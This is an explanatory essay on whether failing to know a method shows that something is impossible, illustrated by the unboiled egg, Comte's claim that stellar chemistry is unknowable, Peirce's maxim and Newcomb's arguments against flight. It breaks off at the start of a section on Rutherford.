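# Does not knowing how to do something show that it is impossible? The argument from unknown future technology

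## What does the argument say, and what does "impossible" mean in it?

The argument from unknown future technology is a reply to people who call something impossible. One person says that nobody can do a certain thing, because nobody can see how to do it. Another answers that nobody can foresee the methods of later generations either, so it is too early to call the thing impossible. Some add that we should instead ask whether we ought to do it. The exchange belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge, and partly to ethics, where writers sometimes base a duty on an ability that nobody yet has.

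The saying "you can't unboil an egg" is an everyday example. The Iron Warrior, an engineering students' newspaper at the University of Waterloo, calls it a stock illustration in thermodynamics and reports that a laboratory has now proved it wrong. Gregory Weiss, a biochemist at the University of California, Irvine, leads the laboratory. His group started with egg whites boiled for 20 minutes at 90 degrees Celsius, according to the university's announcement by Janet Wilson. Boiling breaks some of the bonds that keep the proteins folded, and the proteins then clump into a solid. According to Scientific American's *Unboiled Egg Untangles a Knotty Protein Problem*, the researchers dissolved the solid overnight and spun the solution in a tube until it spread into a layer a few hundred microns thick, in which the molecules could refold without tangling again. They recovered working lysozyme, one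 of several proteins in egg white.

Weiss told the university that his group had "invented a way to unboil a hen egg", but nobody got a raw egg back. The saying that you can't unboil an egg was false if it meant that no one could return a boiled protein to working order, but the experiment doesn't refute it if it meant that no one could restore the whole egg. Many disputes about impossibility also depend on what the claim means, so it helps to write out the reasoning before taking sides.

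### Three arguments

The argument from no known method is short:

1. Nobody can see how to do X.
2. So X is impossible.

The argument from unknown future methods is the usual reply:

1. Nobody can foresee what methods people will have in the future.
2. To know that X is impossible, one would have to know that none of those methods will achieve it.
3. So nobody is justified in calling X impossible.

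The argument from ability to duty goes a step further:

1. We may one day be able to do X.
2. If we are able to do X, the deciding question is whether we ought to do it.
3. So the deciding question about X is whether we ought to do it.

None of these is valid as an argument for what people usually want from it.

The argument from no known method starts from the premise that no method anyone knows achieves X, and concludes that no possible method does. Known methods may be a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the argument needs an extra premise, roughly "if there were a way, somebody would have found it by now". Sometimes that premise is true. Nobody knows how to force a win at noughts and crosses, and because a person can check every line of play in an afternoon, we can conclude that there is no way to force one. A century ago, nobody had made a comparable search of what could be done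 with boiled proteins.

The reply has a matching gap. Franco Cortese states the reply very boldly in *Transhumanism, Technology, and Science*. Cortese, who writes in support of using technology to extend human abilities, observes that it would have been a bad argument in 1968 to call a moon landing infeasible merely because nobody had made one. He is right about that, but he goes on to say that "we have no reason whatsoever to doubt the eventual technological feasibility of anything", and that any given ability is more likely than not to become possible one day. This is a different claim, because "Nobody has shown X to be impossible" only describes our evidence, and X may still be impossible.

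For example, mathematicians proved in 1837 that no one can divide an angle of 60 degrees into three equal parts using only a straightedge and compasses, as Barrow recounts in *Gödel and Physics*. Before anyone had proved this, a defender of unknown future methods could have urged geometers to keep an open mind, perhaps rightly, but anyone who concluded that the construction was possible would have been wrong. The proof also challenges the second premise of the reply. It covers every straightedge-and-compass construction, including those nobody has drawn, so geometers did not need to predict what their successors would try.

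People also go from "possible" to "will happen" without noticing the step. Deutsch and Marletto (2025) distinguish the two in *Constructor theory of time*. Constructor theory is their proposal to express the laws of physics as statements about which changes to physical systems a device could or could not bring about, and a change can be "possible" in this sense even if it never happens. Deutsch has argued elsewhere that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. Even if he is right, they may never acquire that knowledge, or may not want to pay for the result.

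The problem with the argument from ability to duty is the word "may". Philosophers distinguish two senses of such words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains that, in one sense, something is possible if the information we have leaves it open. In the other sense, the claim is about how the world itself could have been. "We may one day be able to do X" normally means that, for all we know, we will be able to do it. But the second premise says that if we actually are able to do X, the deciding question is whether we ought to. Together, the premises show only that, for all we know, that will be the deciding question.

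People do make this third argument in practice. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School notes that discussions in practical ethics often begin with phrases like "In the future there could be a technology that…", and that little can be known at that stage about the technology's mechanism, benefits and risks. Careful authors make weaker claims. In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), published by the National Humanities Center, Jeff McMahan considers whether people should favour the survival of plant-eating species over predators. He holds that we should at least be "clear in advance about the values that should guide such choices" in case science ever makes them available. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Brian Tomasik urges activists to spread concern for wild animals now, because our descendants could use advanced technology to do good or harm on a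 far larger scale.

These writers mostly rely on a conditional duty, such as "if we could do X without making matters worse, we should". Such a duty can leave open whether we are able to do X. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) report that writers on the subject all accept something like the claim that if we could prevent suffering in the wild without risking ecological disaster, we should. Delon and Purves accept it too, but they deny that the condition holds, now or in the foreseeable future. Everyone in this dispute agrees about the "ought" and they disagree only about the "can", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the "ought" must be the deciding question.

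### Kinds of impossibility

The word "impossible" has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences that use "cannot" or a similar word, each true on some reading. For example, nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built planes that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because someone has locked the doors. One way to explain this variety is to treat each "cannot" as relative to a set of facts, so that something is impossible relative to those facts if they rule it out. Speakers hold different facts fixed, often without saying which.

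Three senses of "impossible" matter for the arguments above. Something is mathematically impossible if it contradicts stated axioms or definitions, which a proof can show. Trisecting a 60-degree angle with straightedge and compasses is an example. Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with a law of nature, whatever tools one uses. A machine that puts out more energy than it takes in would violate the conservation of energy. Something is technically impossible if nobody can do it with the knowledge, tools and resources of a given time. The one-hour flight to New York is impossible in this sense.

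Technical impossibility is defined relative to a date. Restoring a boiled protein was technically impossible in 1800 but is possible today. Physical impossibility doesn't depend on the date, though our opinion of what the laws of nature are does change. Whatever conflicts with a law of nature is technically impossible at every date. But something can be technically impossible without conflicting with a law of nature, and people who infer such a law from the lack of a known method in effect assume otherwise.

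People who mean something stronger than "not with today's tools" often say "impossible in principle", but the phrase is ambiguous. It can mean that X contradicts axioms or conflicts with a law of nature. It can also mean that the speaker is very sure no tools will ever be good enough, which is a claim of technical impossibility extended to all future tools. Auguste Comte's nineteenth-century claim that nobody could ever learn the chemistry of the stars is a famous example of this ambiguity. One can usually find out which meaning is intended by asking which axiom or law X would break. A speaker who has a mathematical or physical impossibility in mind can name it. If the speaker instead lists instruments that would not work, they are making a forecast about all instruments from a sample of present ones, which is the argument from no known method.

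Two physicists have proposed classifications that divide the cases differently from this one. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, separates people's reasons for doubting that progress is possible from the ways in which it might really be impossible. People doubt because of a no-go theorem (a proof in physics that a goal is out of reach if certain assumptions hold), an argument that the goal is impracticable, or long efforts that have led nowhere. The three corresponding situations are that the laws of nature do not allow the goal, that it is possible in theory but impossible in practice, and that it is possible in both but people cannot achieve it yet.

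In Prospect's *The impossible made possible* (2008), Michio Kaku sorts impossibilities by how long they might take to become possible. Class I impossibilities, which include invisibility, teleportation and starships, violate no known law and may become possible within decades or a century. Class II impossibilities, such as time travel and journeys through wormholes, do not seem to violate any known law either, but might take centuries to millennia. Class III impossibilities do violate known laws. Lippincott (2008) notes in the review *Theories of possibility* that Kaku's book *Physics of the Impossible* puts only perpetual motion machines and precognition in this class.

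Class III is physical impossibility, judged by the laws as we now know them. Classes I and II are both technical impossibility, separated by a guess about when the technology might arrive. The guess is rough. Lippincott gives the book's figure for Class II as "millennia to millions of years", while the article of the same year has centuries to millennia. Kaku has no class for mathematical impossibility, and none for Hossenfelder's middle case, things that physics permits but that will never be achievable in practice. The second omission matters more because so many real disputes are about such cases. One of her examples is detecting a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. A detector the size of Jupiter would not register one in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. If that is right, the obstacle seems to be more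 an indirect consequence of the laws of nature than a shortage of resources. Her other example, a particle collider the size of the Milky Way, is more plainly a matter of resources.

Hossenfelder and Kaku also disagree, at least implicitly, about whether anyone can tell which class a thing belongs to. Hossenfelder thinks nobody can be certain, because a proof applies to the world only through a theory that may be false, and "no proof is ever better than its assumptions". Kaku's history with invisibility supports her view. He used to tell his optics students that invisibility was impossible, which would have put it in Class III. He argued from Snell's law, which governs how light bends on entering glass, that invisibility would require light to exceed its speed limit. In 2006 physicists at Duke University and Imperial College hid an object from microwaves using rings of copper and other materials,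 and Kaku now says that his argument had assumed a uniform medium.

Hossenfelder overreaches when she treats a long lack of progress as equivalent to "not yet possible", because people would also make no progress if the laws of nature ruled the thing out. Her conclusion requires only the weaker claim that a lack of progress does not, by itself, show which of the three situations we are in.

### Task and method

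In several of these examples, a correct judgment that one method could not achieve something was mistaken for a judgment that nobody could achieve it by any method. The second claim does not follow from the first. Kaku's students heard the second, although the argument supported only the first.

Deutsch and Marletto build this distinction into their definitions. A task is a pair consisting of a physical system with some starting property and the same system with some final property. The specification leaves out what happens in between and how long it takes, and it must not mention the device that does the work. A task is impossible if there is a limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably any device could perform it; otherwise it is possible. Because this definition covers all devices, a survey of existing ones does not establish that a task is impossible.

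Whether a task is possible can depend on small details of its description. Deutsch and Marletto give an example with qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, each of which can point one way or the other along some axis in space. For any given axis, a device could flip the qubits that lie along it. But quantum theory rules out a single device that can flip a qubit whatever its axis, without information about that axis. Deutsch and Marletto also require some measurable sign that the device has finished. Otherwise a computer that displayed "yes", then "no", over and over, would count as having decided a question that no computer can decide.

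Sometimes the method is part of the task. The trisection problem allows only a straightedge and compasses; with a ruler that carries two marks, one can trisect any angle. Cortese makes an exception for abilities "wherein you limit or specify the route of implementation", such as working out the state of every atom in the Eiffel Tower from one atom in a fingernail. He also grants that it is far more credible to call something infeasible within a given time, that is, technically impossible. But fixing the method too early can hide other ways to reach the same goal. In the 1930s, as Physics World's *Mission impossible* recalls, British scientists looked into a radio "death ray" against enemy aircraft and soon found it impossible. The same work led them to detect aircraft by radio, which became radar. They could not destroy aircraft with a radio beam, but their work did help defend the country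 against them.

Once the task is clear, we can ask what evidence would show that it is impossible in each sense. Showing mathematical impossibility requires a proof and some reason to think that the axioms describe the task people care about. Showing physical impossibility requires a well-tested law and a derivation showing that the task conflicts with it. If the derivation is a no-go theorem, each of its assumptions also needs support. Evidence that a task is technically impossible at a given date can include a survey of known methods, estimates of cost and energy, and records of failed attempts.

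The claim that something will never be done is hard to justify when no known law forbids it, because the evidence has to apply to methods that nobody has thought of. That evidence might be a limit on resources that holds for every method, a failed search by people who would probably have succeeded if success were possible, or the share of similar claims that turned out to be true (the base rate).

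The most direct evidence that something is possible is doing it. Less direct evidence comes from existence proofs, which show that something is possible without supplying a usable method, as when nature already does it. Hens' cells were folding lysozyme into its working shape long before Weiss put any in a spinning tube. This was good evidence that folded lysozyme broke no law of nature, but it didn't show how to recover the folded protein from a boiled egg.

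## What did Comte say about the stars, and where did he go wrong?

Auguste Comte (1798–1857) founded positivism, a philosophy that limits knowledge to what people can observe and the laws that connect their observations. He made his claim about the stars in the second volume (1835) of *Cours de philosophie positive*, his six-volume survey of the sciences. The volume opens with astronomy, and before describing the science, Comte tried to settle which questions about the heavenly bodies anyone could hope to answer.

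We can conceive of determining their shapes, distances, sizes and motions, he wrote, but we could never study their chemical composition by any means. He also ruled out learning about their minerals, the living things on their surfaces, the density of their atmospheres and their true average temperatures. His reasoning about chemistry went roughly like this:

1. Sight is the only one of our senses that reaches the heavenly bodies.
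2. So we can learn about them only what visual observation can ultimately settle.
3. Visual observation can settle questions of geometry and motion, but not questions of chemistry.
4. So we can never learn what the heavenly bodies are made of.

If Comte's premises were true, his conclusion would follow for every future instrument as well as for those of 1835. He didn't argue that astronomers would never have a method because they had none yet, and he warned his readers against taking the limits of their own understanding for the limits of knowledge. Someone with no mathematics, he observed, cannot understand how anyone could measure the distance to a planet, since nobody can go there. Someone with a little mathematics accepts the distances but denies that anyone could weigh the Sun.

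### Comte's rule for unanswered questions

To avoid this mistake, Comte proposed a rule. If a question about the stars clearly depends in the end only on visual observation, we should declare it "tôt ou tard accessible" (answerable sooner or later). If it clearly requires some other kind of examination, we should exclude it for good. If neither is clear, we should suspend judgment completely until we know more, which he said people are unfortunately seldom willing to do.

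English readers know the rule from Harriet Martineau's condensed translation of 1853, which says we may hope to gain whatever knowledge sight can provide, "whether we at present see the method or not". Batten (2016) quotes the passage at length in *Comte, Mach, Planck, and Eddington*. Comte approved of Martineau's work and, according to the publisher who reissued him in English in 1875, even listed her version in place of his own in his yearly catalogue of sanctioned works.

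Her phrase has no literal counterpart in the French, but it fairly renders what Comte meant. "Sooner or later" already covers questions that nobody can answer yet. For example, he wrote that even before anyone had invented the ingenious means of studying planetary atmospheres, one could have seen that the subject was within reach, because an atmosphere must affect light. By the same rule, he expected astronomers to measure the distance to a star before long, though nobody had yet done so, because this was a question of geometry. Friedrich Bessel published a reliable distance in 1838.

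Most people who retell the story leave all this out. The American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*, for example, quotes the ban on studying composition without the rule that accompanies it. A reader could easily conclude that Comte declared the matter closed because the telescopes of his day were inadequate. His mistake was in the third premise. Visual observation can settle questions of chemistry, because a star's light depends on what the star is made of.

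### How a spectrum identifies an element

Starlight is a mixture of wavelengths. An observer who wants to know what a star contains first passes its light through a narrow slit and spreads it out with a prism or a diffraction grating, which is a surface ruled with many fine parallel lines. A grating sends each wavelength λ off at its own angle θ, according to the formula

d sin θ = mλ,

where d is the spacing of the lines and m is a whole number. The observer measures the angle and works out the wavelength. The resulting band of colours, the spectrum, has dark lines across it where certain wavelengths are weak.

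Interpreting the dark lines requires experiments on Earth. A chemist heats a known element until it glows as a thin gas. The gas gives off bright lines at a few particular wavelengths instead of a continuous rainbow. Sodium, for instance, has a close pair of yellow lines at about 589.0 and 589.6 nanometres.

Twentieth-century physicists explained why. The electrons in an atom can have only certain energies. When an electron drops from a higher energy E₂ to a lower energy E₁, the atom emits light of wavelength

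λ = hc / (E₂ − E₁),

where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. Each element has its own set of energies, and so its own set of wavelengths. An atom can also absorb light, which lifts an electron from the lower energy to the higher. The gap is the same in both directions, so the atom absorbs at the wavelengths at which it emits. In a star, light from the hot, dense layers passes through cooler gas further out, and the atoms in that gas remove their own wavelengths. This produces the dark lines.

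The observer then compares the two spectra. If a star's dark lines fall exactly where sodium has its bright lines, the star's outer layers probably contain sodium. A single match could be a coincidence, so it is better to match several lines. Distance makes the light fainter without changing the pattern. If the star is moving towards or away from us, all its wavelengths shift in the same proportion, so the pattern is still recognisable.

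### From the first lines to the first quantities

When Comte wrote, scientists already had most of what they needed to find out what stars are made of. William Hyde Wollaston first saw dark lines in sunlight in 1802, after he replaced the round hole in Newton's arrangement with a slit, as *Hundred Years of Spectroscopy* recounts. The German optician Joseph Fraunhofer then studied the Sun and a few bright stars in 1814 and 1823. According to *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010), Fraunhofer labelled the strongest solar lines with letters and used a grating to measure some of their wavelengths. He also found that Sirius, Betelgeuse and Venus have different spectra but share certain lines. He noticed that one of the shared lines, a double line he called D, lay exactly where a candle flame has a pair of bright lines. In 1835, the year of Comte's volume, Charles Wheatstone reported that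 he could tell metals apart by the bright lines in their sparks.

Nobody had yet realized that a metal could be identified from the lines in its spectrum, though this now looks obvious. Today in Science History's *Spectroscope Quotes* includes an admission by a speaker at the Chemical Society's jubilee in 1891. He had noticed that different metals produce different lines in an electric arc, but hadn't thought of using the lines to identify the metals. With any reasonable amount of wit, he said, "I ought to have seen the converse".

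In 1849 Léon Foucault observed that the dark D lines of the Sun coincide with bright lines produced in the laboratory. In 1859, 24 years after Comte's verdict, Gustav Kirchhoff made the same comparison and deduced that the Sun contains sodium. (The American Institute of Physics mistakenly gives the gap as 14 years.) In 1860 Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen published the bright-line spectra of many elements and suggested that scientists could now begin to analyse the Sun and stars. Kirchhoff then mapped hundreds of dark solar lines. Between 1861 and 1863 he reported iron, calcium, magnesium, sodium, nickel and chromium in the Sun's outer layers, and possibly cobalt, barium, copper and zinc.

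Work on the stars followed almost at once. William Huggins and William Miller fitted a two-prism spectroscope to the eight-inch telescope at Huggins's private observatory in London. By 1864 they had described the spectra of about 50 stars. They recorded the positions of 70 lines in Aldebaran and reported nine elements there: sodium, magnesium, hydrogen, calcium, iron, bismuth, thallium, antimony and mercury. Hearnshaw notes that they had evidently misidentified the lines of the last four. Four errors in nine is a poor record, and it shows how easily lines can coincide by chance. But Comte had said that nobody could learn anything about the composition of a star, so even one correct element was enough to refute him.

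Within a few years, astronomers could even find elements in the sky that chemists had never handled. Norman Lockyer found helium in the Sun's outer atmosphere in 1868, and William Ramsay did not study its spectrum in a laboratory until 1895.

Astronomers took much longer to find out how much of each element a star contains, because the strength of a spectral line depends on the temperature and pressure of the gas as well as on the amount of the element. For example, a hydrogen atom can produce a dark line in visible light only if its electron is already at the second energy level. At the temperature of the Sun's surface, only about one hydrogen atom in 200 million is in that state. Anyone who judged amounts by line strength alone would therefore badly underestimate the hydrogen.

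In 1920 the Indian physicist Meghnad Saha supplied a large part of what was missing. He worked out what share of the atoms in a hot gas have lost an electron, which matters because an atom that has lost an electron produces different lines. In simplified form, his result is

N₊Nₑ / N₀ ≈ C T^(3/2) e^(−χ/kT).

Here N₀, N₊ and Nₑ are the numbers of intact atoms, atoms missing one electron and free electrons in a given volume. T is the temperature, χ is the energy needed to remove the electron, k is Boltzmann's constant, and C is roughly constant for a given element. With this formula, astronomers could begin to separate the effects of temperature and composition.

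In her 1925 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Cecilia Payne used Saha's theory to estimate the relative amounts of 18 elements in the atmospheres of stars. She found that stars of different types have much the same composition, and that they consist overwhelmingly of hydrogen and helium. The astronomer Henry Norris Russell, who reviewed her work, urged her to describe the hydrogen result as "almost certainly not real". Four years later he analysed 56 elements in the Sun and reached the same conclusion as Payne. The dispute continued, and in 1934 Albrecht Unsöld proposed a Sun with only about 14 hydrogen atoms for every metal atom. But in 1939 Rupert Wildt identified a form of hydrogen with an extra electron as the likely source of a large, unexplained part of the Sun's opacity. The next year Bengt Strömgren used this finding to calculate that the Sun has between 1,000 and 16,000 hydrogen atoms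 for every metal atom.

Hearnshaw concludes that it took a century to prove Comte wrong. This is too generous to Comte, who had ruled out every kind of chemical knowledge. Kirchhoff refuted him for the Sun in 24 years, and Huggins and Miller did so for the stars in 29. The quantitative answer did take a century, and Hearnshaw shows convincingly that this was because it required atomic theory, a theory of how light passes through gas, better spectrographs and long series of laboratory measurements. An astronomer in 1900 could have said correctly that nobody knew how to measure the composition of a star, and even someone with a good argument that it could be done would have had no idea when.

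The work also depended on knowing the stars' temperatures, which Comte had declared unknowable too. Hearnshaw reports that an error of 100 degrees in a star's temperature can change the estimated ratio of iron to hydrogen by about 50 per cent. Comte had assumed that finding a star's temperature would require calculating its exchanges of heat, and therefore knowing its interior and how its atmosphere absorbs heat. He may have been right that this could not be done in 1835. But in 1909 Johannes Wilsing and Julius Scheiner, at Potsdam, estimated temperatures by comparing the brightness of stars through five coloured filters with that of a calibrated lamp. Their estimates had large systematic errors but put the stars in the correct order.

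### Where the false premise came from

Comte gave little support for the premise that failed. He began by saying that astronomers have only sight, but a few pages later he wrote that they have only two means of discovery, measuring angles and counting elapsed time. The second claim is much narrower, because eyes also register colour and brightness, and Comte never explained why these could tell us nothing about a star. Even the narrower claim doesn't rule out spectroscopy, since an observer with a grating finds wavelengths by measuring angles.

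He also held that astronomers cannot experiment. They cannot experiment on the stars themselves, but Kirchhoff and Bunsen could experiment on sodium in Heidelberg, and what they learned applied to sodium everywhere. Comte had treated the study of the stars as if it could use only observations of the stars.

Comte took the third premise, that studying composition calls for more than sight, as evident. One could object that this premise still depends on the argument from no known method. Perhaps he believed it because chemists in his day worked on samples, and he couldn't imagine how anyone could do without one. That may well explain his belief, but it isn't the reason he gave.

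On either reading, he should have put the question in his third class and suspended judgment. Hearnshaw thinks Comte had evidently not read Fraunhofer, whose papers contained the first small clues. He would have learned from them that starlight differs from star to star in ways that have nothing to do with shape, distance or motion. He would not have learned that chemistry was within reach, since nobody then knew what the spectral lines were. But anyone who knew of these differences and didn't know their cause had no good reason to be certain about what light could reveal.

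The case therefore supports the argument from unknown future methods less than people suppose. Comte did make a claim about all future methods, and he was wrong. But his verdict of physical impossibility rested on a mistaken claim about what can reach us from the stars, not on a failure to foresee an invention. Prisms, gratings and published spectra of stars already existed, so he had more evidence about that claim available than he used, and critics could have tested it in 1835 without predicting anything.

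His first premise has since proved false too. Physicists have detected neutrinos from the Sun and gravitational waves from colliding black holes, and neither is a form of light. But these detections played no part in the refutation. UNLV's *Auguste Comte* points out that spectroscopy is itself a kind of visual observation, even though a device usually does the recording. Huggins and Miller therefore learned the chemistry of the stars within the limits Comte had set.

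Batten defends Comte on other grounds, arguing that he accurately reflected the views of the leading scientists of his day. Bessel wrote to Alexander von Humboldt that astronomers should measure positions and orbits precisely, and that anything else they might learn about the heavenly bodies was "not the proper concern of astronomy". George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, wanted national observatories to have useful tasks that would keep astronomers from "mere fanciful abstractions". These quotations show that Comte's definition of astronomy was conventional, but not that Bessel or Airy thought the chemistry of the stars unknowable. Bessel called such knowledge worth attention, which suggests that he thought people could acquire some of it. Airy started a spectroscopy programme at Greenwich after Kirchhoff showed how to study the stars' chemistry.

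### Peirce's rule against blocking inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who knew the science first-hand, drew a general lesson from Comte's case. *Charles Sanders Peirce and the first absolute measurement standard* (Crease, 2009) reports that the Harvard College Observatory acquired its first spectroscope in 1867 and that Peirce helped its director observe the spectra of stars.

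In a manuscript of about 1899, Peirce wrote that the maxim "Do not block the way of inquiry" deserves a place on every wall of the city of philosophy. He listed four ways philosophers break it: they assert things with absolute confidence, declare that something can never be known, call some part of science ultimate and inexplicable, or claim that a law has reached its final form. Comte was his example of the second. Peirce observed that it is easy to name a question nobody can answer today, but risky to say that nobody will answer it tomorrow. In drafts for *A Neglected Argument* (1908), he called Comte the long-time chief of a band of people who bar off roads of inquiry.

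Peirce embellished the story. In his version, someone challenges Comte to name a thing that nobody could ever find out, and Comte picks the chemistry of the stars. Comte's nineteenth lesson contains no such challenge, and the claim follows from his general account of astronomy. Peirce also wrote that the ink was scarcely dry before the spectroscope arrived, but Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun 24 years after the book was published.

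There is also little sign that Comte held anyone back. Astronomers did neglect the spectra of stars for nearly four decades after Fraunhofer's early work, which Hearnshaw at first finds surprising. But he attributes the revival of the 1860s to Kirchhoff and Bunsen's groundwork in the laboratory, and he doesn't suggest that Comte had discouraged earlier work. Still, the danger that Peirce describes is real. Comte wanted to keep people from pursuing questions they could never answer, and an astronomer who took his advice would have had no reason to point a spectroscope at Aldebaran. A false claim that something is impossible does harm when people believe it, partly because they then stop doing the work that would expose the mistake.

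If a question really can't be answered, on the other hand, saying so saves researchers the effort of trying. Peirce said that researchers should consider the economics of research, and no one can do that without judging some questions more promising than others. His rule makes most sense as advice about how to hold such judgments. A researcher may decide that a question isn't worth pursuing at present and leave it open for others, as Comte's third class would have allowed.

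By 1903 Peirce was defending a stronger position. Magnus (2005), in *Peirce*, discusses a lecture manuscript in which Peirce recommends never thinking any definite problem "incapable of being solved to any assignable degree of perfection". Peirce believed that history supported this maxim, and he again used Comte as his example. (The mathematician David Hilbert later used Comte similarly.) This is weak evidence, because Peirce picked a verdict he already knew to be false, and one such case cannot show how often such verdicts are false, let alone that all of them are.

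Magnus objects that later physics counts against Peirce's maxim. On many interpretations of quantum mechanics, there are states of the world that nobody can discover beyond a certain precision. General relativity allows for facts that no observer can discover because of the structure of spacetime. For example, it seems impossible for anyone to influence their own past, but the theory implies that if this is impossible, no observer could ever find that out. Magnus points out that anyone who says physicists ought to follow the maxim anyway can no longer cite the practice of physicists in its favour. Either theory may turn out to be wrong, so his examples don't prove that these facts are unknowable, but they show that scientists can have serious reasons, of a kind Comte lacked, for calling something unknowable.

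A logical argument known as Fitch's paradox raises a different difficulty for Peirce, whose theory of knowledge commits him to the view that all truths are knowable. Suppose that nobody ever knows some truth, p. Then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is also true. But nobody can know this longer statement, because they would have to know p, which would make the second half false. So if there is even one truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody can know. Dabay (2016), in *Knowability, the end of inquiry, and epistemic hope*, treats this as a potentially decisive objection to Peirce's theory, but proposes to rescue much of the theory by letting inquiry go on without end. The unknowable truth in the paradox is a peculiar one, constructed so that nobody can know it, and a chemist could still find out p itself. But the argument does refute the claim that every truth is knowable,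 unless every truth is also known at some point, and it does so without any assumption about the instruments people will have.

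## How did other well-known verdicts of impossibility fail?

Comte's reasoning failed because of one false premise about starlight. People who tell his story often also cite Simon Newcomb on flight, Ernest Rutherford on atomic power and Lord Kelvin on the age of the Earth. Ernst Abbe's limit on the microscope belongs with them, but it is unusual because his formula still holds even though people can now see much smaller things than it seemed to allow. These men made different mistakes, and one or two of them made hardly any.

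### Newcomb on flight

Newcomb (1835–1909) was one of the most famous astronomers of his time. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (McClure's Magazine, 1901), he argued that a machine able to carry a man would require a new metal or a new force. He returned to the subject in The Independent in October 1903 and combined the two articles in the last chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

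Newcomb's main argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. He imagined a machine that fit in a watch-case and could carry one button around a room. He gave no weights, but suppose the machine weighs 1 gram and the button 4 grams, so that the wings can support 5 grams.

| Size | Machine weighs | Wings support | Left for the load |
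|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 g | 5 g | 4 g (one button) |
| 2 | 8 g | 20 g | 12 g (three buttons) |
| 4 | 64 g | 80 g | 16 g (four buttons) |
| 8 | 512 g | 320 g | nothing: it cannot fly |

A machine n times the original size can carry 5n² − n³ grams. This is never more than 19 grams, and it reaches zero when n is 5, so no enlarged copy of the watch-case machine could carry a passenger.

The arithmetic is correct, but it holds the speed fixed. The lift on a wing is

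L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and tilt. Because lift grows with the square of the speed, the machine in the last row could hold itself up by flying a little over a quarter faster. To carry as large a load for its weight as the original did, it would have to fly √8, or about 2.8, times as fast.

Newcomb wrote that a plane at any given tilt will bear any weight if it moves fast enough, and that one ten feet square could carry a man at no more than a few hundred feet per second. He said the whole problem was to give it the speed. His scaling law, which he called a more fundamental difficulty than the practical ones, is therefore about engines. The power a machine needs is its air resistance times its speed. If the shape and tilt stay the same, doubling every dimension multiplies the weight and the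 resistance by 8 and the speed needed by √2, so the machine needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb reckoned that a steam engine doubled in the same way would deliver between four and eight times the power. A bigger machine therefore needs an engine with more power for its weight, and we can find out whether one exists only by examining engines.

Newcomb seems not to have looked very hard at the available engines, since he discussed steam and electricity but not petrol. In 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize by flying a petrol-driven airship three and a half miles and back in half an hour, as Octave Chanute recalled in a 1904 article quoted by Today in Science History. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine also ran on petrol, and it produced about 12 horsepower and weighed some 180 pounds. Even steam had done better than Newcomb allowed. In 1896 Samuel Langley flew an unmanned steam-driven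 model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile over the Potomac, five years before Newcomb predicted that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

He also treated the wing as a single sheet. In 1901 he wished for a metal so light that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would weigh no more than a ton, yet be as stiff as a board. Aluminium is nearly light enough but far too flexible. The Wrights stretched cotton over a wooden frame and braced two wings against each other with struts and wires, so the stiffness came from the arrangement of the parts. Newcomb had partly conceded that arrangement matters. When Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could escape the law by, in effect, multiplying small machines, Newcomb agreed and said he had meant the law only for machines built on the same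 model.

Newcomb also objected that a pilot who slowed down would plummet, so nobody could land and any engine failure would be fatal. Yet Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides without an engine in the 1890s. He died after one of them, so Newcomb had reason to think flying dangerous, but the other landings show that a machine without power need not plummet.

Newcomb was better at criticising his opponents. He pointed out that birds don't prove that people can fly, because a flying machine must also carry a pilot weighing about 150 pounds. He also rejected the inference "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", which is the argument from unknown future methods in its crudest form.

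People often misreport Newcomb's conclusion. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* lists a famous line in which he calls flight by heavier-than-air machines "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", and notes that nobody who quotes it gives a source. The same goes for his supposed 1888 remark that we were nearing the limit of what we can know about astronomy. In the 1906 book he did write that his demonstration was as complete as any demonstration of a physical fact could be, but he restricted it to known substances, machinery and forces. He thought it possible that new discoveries would let people fly between continents.

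So Newcomb's verdict was one of technical impossibility, and even that was wrong, because the Wrights flew using wood, cotton, wire and a petrol engine, all of them already known. They had been flying for more than two years when the book came out, but Newcomb didn't mention it. In 1911, *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* in Scientific American set his sentence beside the news of Harry Atwood's long-distance flight.

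Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic too. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, quoted in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he confessed to telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. He was accepting a medal at the time, so he may have embellished the story. But he had reason to be pessimistic in 1901, because that summer's glider had produced much less lift than the brothers had expected from published tables. They then built a wind tunnel, made their own tables, and flew in 1903. Wilbur had badly misjudged how long flight would take, but he had not concluded that it was impossible.

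### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is famous for dismissing atomic power as "moonshine" at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, but versions of his remark differ in important ways. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in Nature, he warned people who looked for sources of power in atomic transmutations that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable from London in the Otago Daily Times, reports him as saying that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Another common version limits the remark to "the means at present at our disposal", and with that limit it was correct.

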